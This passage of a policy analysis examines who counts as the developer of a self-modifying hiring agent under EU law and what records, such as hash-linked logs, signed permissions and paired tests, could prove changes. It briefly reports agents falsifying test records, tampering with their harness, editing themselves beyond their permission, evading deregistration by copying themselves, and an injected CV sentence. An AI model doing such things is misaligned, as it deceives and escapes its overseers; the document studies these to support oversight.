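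Reviewing a thousand proposed edits at fifteen minutes each would take a person 250 hours. An automatic gate can filter out most edits first. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, the credit agent's gate accepted only 1.9 per cent of proposals. At that rate, a person would have to review about 19 of the thousand edits, which would take under five hours. Edits from an agent that writes its own code would probably take longer to understand than the credit agent's did.

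The obvious way to get around the rule is to have someone sign without reviewing the changes. Yew and colleagues warn that firms may add a "human veneer" to an automated system, and that people tend to rely too much on AI advice. An employee who receives nineteen edits on a Friday afternoon, each with a confident summary from the agent, may approve them all. A firm might even hire somebody with no assets to sign everything. Making the employing company the developer would deal with the signer's lack of assets, but only partly with the lack of review.

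Leibo and colleagues considered a milder rule, in which every AI must have an identifiable owner or guardian. They rejected it as insufficient because owners die or hide behind anonymous companies, and those who can be found may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the AI did. Requiring acceptance of each version answers the last objection fairly well, since a company can hardly disclaim a version it approved, but it doesn't help when owners die or hide. It is hardest to apply when an agent changes itself without waiting for approval, because the change violates the rule but the rule doesn't identify a developer.

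### A lost operator and a thousand small changes

Two test cases show the differences between the rules more clearly than the hiring agent does. In the first, someone downloads A's published weights, builds an agent, rents computers under a false name and disappears. The agent earns enough to pay its own bills and keeps changing itself. In the second, the hiring agent makes a thousand changes, none of which is substantial on its own.

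| Rule | The operator has disappeared | A thousand small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original provider | The missing builder, or A for the weights alone | B, with no need to count |
| Authorisation | The missing operator | Whoever gave the general permission |
| Operation | The missing operator | C |
| Size of the change | The missing operator, if the change was large enough | Nobody, unless someone adds the changes together |
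| Size of the company | A, if it is large enough, but only for its own conduct | The same company as before |
| Degree of control | Perhaps A, as the only party a victim can find | A, B and C, in shares that are hard to calculate |
| Acceptance | Nobody, and the agent is running illegally | Whoever accepted each version |

*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that someone who takes a model with published weights, adds the software that lets it act in a loop and connects it to a live database has fundamentally altered it. The distinction between provider and deployer then no longer holds. This is a good reason to treat the missing operator as the developer, but it doesn't help a victim find that person.

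In this case, A is the developer under every rule that identifies one. Making A pay might compensate victims, but A can't switch off the agent. The company that rents out the computers is better placed to do that. None of the seven rules clearly covers that company, though an acceptance rule could require it to check that somebody had accepted the version it was hosting.

The thousand changes are a problem for any rule that depends on a single event. Nannini and colleagues write that an agent's modification "is not a discrete event; it is a continuous process", and that older EU product law was not designed for this. Adding the changes together only partly solves the problem. Suppose the law allows 5 per cent of an agent's decisions to differ from those of the assessed version, and each change alters a different 0.05 per cent of them. The first 100 changes reach the limit, so whoever makes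 the 101st becomes the developer, even though that change is no larger than the others.

Rules based on a lasting relationship avoid this problem, because B sold the agent and C runs it however many times it changes. An acceptance rule can also avoid it if it lets a person accept a tested range of versions at once, as with the EU's pre-determined changes.

### Making the AI itself responsible

The strongest argument for giving the duties to the AI itself is that there may be no operator to hold them. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider "a specific legal status for robots in the long run", according to Out-Law's *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*. By 2020 Parliament had moved away from the idea. On the day it called for rules on operators' liability, it also adopted a text on intellectual property specifying that AI should not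 have legal personality, as Lexgo reported.

The main objection is that a legal duty means little if nobody can enforce it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that no AI system has legal personality yet and that a court cannot put one in jail. Companies are legal persons, but identifiable humans ultimately stand behind them. A firm could also try to escape its liabilities by assigning them to an AI with no money. Existing law doesn't offer a halfway status either. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents in the common law sense, unlike an employee who acts for a company.

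Recent defenders of legal personality for AI treat it as a practical tool. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) says there is little doubt that a state could grant it, and mentions proposals to create a legal entity for the driving system of a self-driving car. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that a fictional personality, like a company's, would let an AI own property, sign contracts and appear in court. Lawmakers could choose the AI's rights and duties without first deciding what kind of being it is.

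Leibo and colleagues defend the idea for AIs whose owners nobody can identify. They draw on maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship to pay a claim when its owner can't be made to appear. A court could similarly seize an AI's money or cancel the registration that lets it do business. For AIs that do have owners, they suggest compulsory insurance or a separate fund modeled on the money Roman slave owners set aside for slaves to trade with.

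Unlike a ship, an AI that loses its registration might copy itself and start again under another name. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this and propose permanent identities and records of which AI created which. In one version of their scheme, model makers would refuse to serve agents without valid credentials. That would not stop the agent in the test case, which runs on its own copy of published weights.

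Even if legal personality worked, it would mainly help with compensation. A fund can pay a victim, but an authority also needs someone to test the next version. If the agent certifies its own changes, nobody independent has checked them.

### Which rules can be combined

The seven rules serve different purposes, so a law can use several of them. The original-provider, authorisation, operation and acceptance rules each identify a party. The size of a change is better used to decide when a new assessment is due, with another rule determining who must carry it out. The size of a company can determine how demanding the duties are. Sharing by control suits compensation after harm, but works less well for tasks such as documentation, which each firm may leave to the others.

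Existing proposals already mix them, as the FRONTIER Act does with its compute threshold and its tiers of company size.

Two rules conflict when they give the same task to different parties. B and C can't both be the only provider of one copy, so a law that uses both the original-provider and operation rules needs an order of priority. Dividing the tasks can avoid the conflict. B could be responsible for the limits built into the agent, and C for monitoring its results and switching it off.

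An acceptance rule needs a fallback for changes that nobody accepted, so it combines well with the other rules. If B sold an agent that could put a new version into use without approval, B would be responsible for that version. If C bypassed the approval step, C would be responsible. A court could still divide the cost of any harm between them according to fault, even though only one of them had to test and document the new version.

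This combination would cover the thousand small changes, as long as the parties could prove which version was running. It would not solve the case of the missing operator, for which a law would also have to impose duties on the companies that host agents or create a fund that pays victims when nobody else can.

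## What records would show who changed the system

Each of the seven rules depends on facts that somebody has to prove. An authority investigating the hiring agent may need to know whether the agent changed, who permitted the change, who was running the agent at the time, how much computing it used, and whether it became more capable or more dangerous. The authority can answer some of these questions from ordinary business records. To answer the rest, it needs records that someone began keeping before the agent changed, because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

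### When a changed agent is still the same agent

Proving that an agent has become a new system requires a test of what counts as new. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Andrea Ferrario adapts one from the philosophy of artifacts. An AI system remains the same system between two dates if all of these match:

- its function, meaning what its maker designed it to do
- its trustworthiness profile, meaning the requirements it must meet in its setting, such as accuracy and fairness, and how to measure each
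- its trustworthiness level, a single score for how well it meets them.

Ferrario gives the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. The provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints and a new type of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. The provider insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians disagree. Under Ferrario's test, the new constraints alter the profile, so the clinicians are right unless the provider had planned for the changes and the score held up.

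The promotion module gives the hiring agent a new function, so the agent becomes a different system. Nightly retraining doesn't change the function or the profile, so whether it makes the agent a different system depends on the score. Ferrario suggests dividing scores into a few bands and considering a new assessment when a system moves from one band to another. This works well for slow drift because the edges of the bands stay fixed however many small steps the agent takes.

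The single score is a weakness, though. Ferrario accepts that a temporary fall in one quality may be tolerable if the others stay high. A hiring agent could therefore become more accurate and less fair to older applicants while its score stays within its band. An authority would probably want a separate minimum for fairness.

Ferrario's test can also compare two copies on the same day. The AI Act has no criterion of its own for comparing copies of hiring tools this way. Firm B has five hundred customers whose agents all edit themselves. If retailer C's copy starts rejecting older applicants, an authority has to decide whether B must also correct the other 499. Under the test, evidence about one copy applies to another only while their function, profile and score all match, so B would need a current score for every copy. Ferrario presents the test as a conceptual tool, not a proven compliance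 procedure, and it does not identify who made a change.

### Where the agent ends

Anyone comparing two versions must also decide what belongs to a version. Nannini and colleagues argue that substantial modification is "unmeasurable by design" unless the agent's running state has a defined boundary. The running state includes the tools the agent can call, what it remembers and the policies that bind it. An agent's answers vary somewhat from run to run even when the system hasn't changed, and nobody can tell this variation from a real change without being able to restore the state behind a particular answer.

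Suppose the agent ranks an applicant third on Monday and ninth when it repeats the ranking on Thursday. The difference may be chance, or it may come from a note that the agent saved on Tuesday. If B's records cover the weights and prompts but not the memory, they will show the same version on both days. The records for the hiring agent should therefore cover its weights, prompts, tool code, memory, permissions and the test that decides which edits go live.

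At a minimum, Nannini and colleagues want providers to save snapshots of the running state at set intervals, monitor behaviour against the original assessment, raise an automatic alarm when behaviour drifts too far, and have a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. Snapshots at intervals could miss quick changes, so taking one whenever anything inside the boundary changes would be safer.

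If the weights change every night, saving each version takes a lot of storage. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about one terabyte at two bytes per parameter, so a year of nightly copies would fill about 365 terabytes. If the agent trains only a small adapter each night, B or C can save the adapters and keep one copy of the original weights.

### Fingerprints and linked logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one letter of a prompt gives a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

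B can fingerprint the agent's scaffold and weights on the day of sale, and anyone with access to C's copy can repeat the calculation later. If the results differ, the agent has changed. Investigators still need the files themselves to see how much it changed, because correcting a date format and deleting an age filter both produce an entirely new fingerprint.

A linked log shows the order of the changes because each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, as in the credit agent's log. The example below uses invented fingerprints, shortened to four characters.

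| Entry | Change recorded | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March: prompt 9c07 replaces a41f | None | 5e2b |
| 2 | 2 March: the agent adds promotion module 63d8 | 5e2b | d810 |
| 3 | 3 March: weights 31c4 replace 77aa | d810 | 0f6e |

Suppose someone at C later removes the promotion module from entry 2. The entry's fingerprint changes to, say, 4b93, but entry 3 still contains d810, so the two no longer match. The person could also rewrite entry 3, but that would change its fingerprint from 0f6e, and anyone outside C who had saved 0f6e would notice. If nobody outside C had saved it, C could rewrite the whole log without leaving a trace.

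*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) reports a test of this method on ten successive versions of a model's weights from a simulated training run. Each link also included a fingerprint of the training data, tying each version to its data. The researchers changed the third version by just 0.01 and recalculated the chain. All eight fingerprints from the third to the tenth changed, so someone who had kept only the original tenth fingerprint could have detected the edit.

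Linked records are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping and points to their use at internet scale in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The paper also describes a system that signs the record of a complete agent session and adds a trusted time stamp. Existing tools for recording how software was built suit agents poorly because they assume a fixed sequence of steps, while an agent's steps vary from run to run.

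A linked log shows when an entry has been altered, but if the agent changes its tools without logging the change, every link still matches. An inspector can catch the unlogged change by fingerprinting the running agent and comparing the result with the latest entry, unless the agent has already restored the old version.

Few self-modifying systems keep such records for outsiders. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* compares the credit agent's design with nine others, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, and finds that none of the nine produces a record of its changes for an external reviewer.

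### Who permitted a change and who was in control

A digital signature can connect a permission to the person who gave it. The signer uses a secret key to sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether the file has changed since.

C's head of recruitment might sign a permission, valid until 30 June, that lets the agent edit the prompts and tools it uses to rank job applicants but not read staff files. A separate program would check each edit against this permission before it went live, and add the permission's fingerprint to the log. The program would reject the promotion module because the permission doesn't cover it. If the module ran anyway, the log would show either that the program had made a mistake or that somebody had bypassed it.

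*MutMem* (2026) applies signed authorisation to changes in an agent's stored memory. It also describes MemLineage, a related system that attaches a signature for each party to memory entries and tracks which entries derive from which. This is meant to stop an agent from using untrusted material to justify a sensitive action. If an applicant hid the sentence "the manager has approved access to staff files" in a CV, the agent's memory of that sentence would still record the CV as its source.

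A signed permission can still be vague, such as "may write new tools to improve results". The signature proves only that someone used the signing key. An agent that can reach the key can sign its own permissions, so the key should be on a device outside the agent's control.

Evidence of control comes from more ordinary records. The cloud company's account records show who rented the computers, access records show who could stop the agent, and B's update server may show when it last connected to C's copy. This last record matters for EU product liability, where B's ability to send updates can decide the case.

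None of these records shows that anyone used the control they had. To prove that human oversight took place, Nannini and colleagues want a record of each proposed action, the notice sent to the responsible person, that person's decision and reasons, and what happened next. If a manager at C began using the promotion scores in June, such a record would show when C adopted the new use and who made that decision.

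### Measuring the computing

Cloud companies typically charge for chips by the hour, so somebody has to convert hours into FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, 4×10^14 useful operations a second, the hiring agent's large training run took about 8.33 million chip-hours. C's bill shows the hours but not the speed. If each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second, the run used no more than

8.33 million × 3,600 × 10^15 = 3×10^25 FLOP.

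This equals the EU's one-third threshold for firm A's model, so C could use the bill alone to show that it had not exceeded the threshold, but with no margin. C would need the training software's records to prove that the true figure was 1.2×10^25.

A bill also does not show what the chips were used for. Ranking applicants, generating training data and updating weights can all appear as the same chip-hours, but the European Commission's guidelines count only some of this computing. Running all training in a separate account would make the bill more useful. The total would still be incomplete if the agent rented computers from several companies or used chips that C owned, which would not appear on a rental bill.

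The meter is useful mainly because neither the agent nor C writes its records. An agent that can alter every file on C's machines cannot alter the cloud company's invoice without breaking into that company too.

### How many tests reveal a real drop

Showing that behaviour changed requires running the old and new versions on the same cases. The credit agent's gate uses a statistical test for improvements that works equally well in reverse. Give n job applications to both versions. Let b be the number that only the old version shortlists, and c the number that only the new version shortlists. The measured drop g and its variance v are

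g = (b − c) / n

v = (b + c) / n² − (b − c)² / n³

and the drop is larger than chance would normally explain if g − 1.96√v is above zero.

Suppose the old version shortlists 20 per cent of applicants over fifty and the new one 18 per cent. Out of every 100 applications, the old version alone shortlists four and the new version alone shortlists two. With n = 100, g is 0.02 and √v is about 0.024, so the result is 0.02 − 0.048 = −0.028. The drop could easily be due to chance. With n = 600, b is 24, c is 12 and √v is just under 0.010, so the result is about 0.0005, which barely passes.

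Real samples rarely match the average this closely. With 600 applications, the test would miss a true drop of this size almost half the time. B would need about 1,170 applications to detect it four times out of five, or about 6,000 per version if it tested each version on different applicants.

The number of applications needed also depends heavily on which versions B compares. The table uses the earlier example of slow drift, in which the shortlisting rate falls by 0.02 percentage points a night. The rates of disagreement are assumptions.

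| Comparison | Drop in percentage points | Applications on which the versions disagree | Applications needed to catch the drop four times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight's version with last night's | 0.02 | 0.1% | About 196,000 |
| The 2-point drop above | 2 | 6% | About 1,170 |
| The version after a year with the one B assessed | 7.3 | 10% | About 140 |

Only the larger drops can be tested with a realistic number of applications, which is a strong reason to keep the original version working. Testing every night at a 2.5 per cent error rate would also raise about nine false alarms a year, even if the agent never changed.

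A drop in performance between two versions does not show what caused it. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* points out that an agent with the same scaffold can behave differently if the settings drift or a tool returns different data. The tester should keep the settings constant and replay recorded tool responses. Running the new scaffold with the old weights, and the old scaffold with the new weights, would then help show whether the agent's rewriting or its retraining caused the drop.

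The same method can measure capability by giving both versions a set of programming problems or security tasks. It is harder to apply when several agents work together. Nannini and colleagues found in April 2026 that nobody had published adequate tools for measuring drift in such systems.

### What the EU requires and who keeps the logs

The AI Act will require some of these records. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events relevant to identifying a substantial modification. The Act lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. For a hiring agent, Article 12 does not mention fingerprints, permissions or copies of old versions. But a log that left out the agent's edits would hardly help identify a substantial modification,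 so B would struggle to defend such a log.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up with the July amendments, shows that B must keep automatic logs only if they are under its control, for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. The ten-year rule for B's documentation does not cover these logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same six-month minimum for deployers. If the agent runs on computers that C rents and sends nothing back to B, only C has logs to keep.

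The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for an agent that changes gradually. If C deleted its March logs in October, an investigator the following spring could not trace how the agent had changed over the past year. An injured employee may have up to ten years to sue under EU product liability law. C could argue that it had met the minimum, but a court might find that C should have kept its logs longer because the agent retrains itself every night.

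An authority can require B to hand over logs that B controls, and C must also cooperate with authorities. If B goes bankrupt, national law determines how its documentation stays available, but the Act has no equivalent rule for logs.

Self-modification can also destroy evidence after an accident. Once a provider has reported a serious incident, it must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Suppose the retrained agent sends the employee with a bad back to unload lorries. The rule restricts what B does during its investigation, but the agent may retrain itself again that night without B doing anything. To preserve the evidence, B or C would have to switch off retraining, or at least save a full copy of the agent before it retrains.

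The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for providers' plans for monitoring systems after sale. The logging duties for hiring tools start three months later, along with the other high-risk duties, so B might have little time to adapt its records.

### False records, published weights and secrets

Any record that the agent can edit is weak evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers, for example, reported that the system had falsified test records. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found tampering in the released materials of all five systems it examined: four self-improving agents and one automated research system. Signing or linking a false record only preserves it. Software that the agent cannot change should therefore write the log, and someone outside the firm running the agent should regularly save the log's latest fingerprint.

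Firm A has a different problem because it cannot see what happens to its weights after it publishes them. A can publish a fingerprint of its original model, which proves what it released and lets anyone check whether a copy is unaltered. But one night of retraining changes the fingerprint completely, and nothing in the new one links it to A's model. Only someone with access to C's copy can prove what the model became.

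Logs also contain personal information. The hiring agent's logs could include applicants' ages, work histories and declared injuries. Even a log that records only changes can contain personal information. *MutMem-V2* (2026) warns that its signed receipts may contain identity and storage metadata, and keeps them out of its public evidence. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority wants agents' memory to be erasable and subject to strict retention periods, which conflicts with keeping a log that nobody may alter.

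One compromise is to put only fingerprints in the permanent log and keep the personal data elsewhere. C can then delete an applicant's data without breaking the chain, but nobody can check what the deleted record contained. The fingerprints also need a secret random value mixed in, because without it someone could fingerprint a list of likely names and look for matches.

The firms also have business secrets to protect. B's log may reveal its prompts and acceptance test, and C may not want B to see its staff files. Authorities must treat what they obtain as confidential. When the Commission's AI Office handles a case, the amending regulation (on EUR-Lex) limits access to the file to protect business secrets, but lets the office disclose what it needs to prove an infringement.

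Cryptography may eventually help with this. *NovaFabric* refers to work on proving, without revealing a model's weights, that it achieved a certain test result. B could use such a proof to show that a new version had passed an age-bias test. The proof would not show what the agent did afterwards or who had allowed the change.

### The minimum evidence for each rule

The EU's logging duties do not yet apply to hiring tools, so the last column is an estimate of what companies already collect for billing, security, tax or other legal reasons.

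| Rule | Minimum evidence | Who holds it | Collected today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original provider | The sales record and a fingerprint of the version sold | B, with a copy at C | Sales records, yes; fingerprints of the whole agent, probably seldom |
| Authorisation | A signed permission, and a log linking each edit to it | C for permissions it gives; B for default settings | Partly, as account settings; signed permissions are mostly a research proposal |
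| Operation | Account and access records for the moment the change took effect | C and the cloud company | Mostly, for billing and security |
| Size of the change | For compute, bills, training records and A's original figure; for behaviour, both versions and paired test results | C and the cloud company; A for its own figure; B for the original version | Bills, yes; A must record its figure but need not publish it; paired tests, only if a firm chooses to run them |
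| Size of the company | Revenue and total spending on AI | Each company and its accountants | Revenue, yes; AI spending may not appear separately |
| Degree of control | Records of who could edit, update, monitor and stop the agent | A, B, C and the cloud company, each for its own part | In pieces, which nobody has to combine |
| Acceptance | A named person's signature on the new version's fingerprint, dated before the version ran | The company that accepted it, with a copy out of the agent's reach | Not as a general practice |
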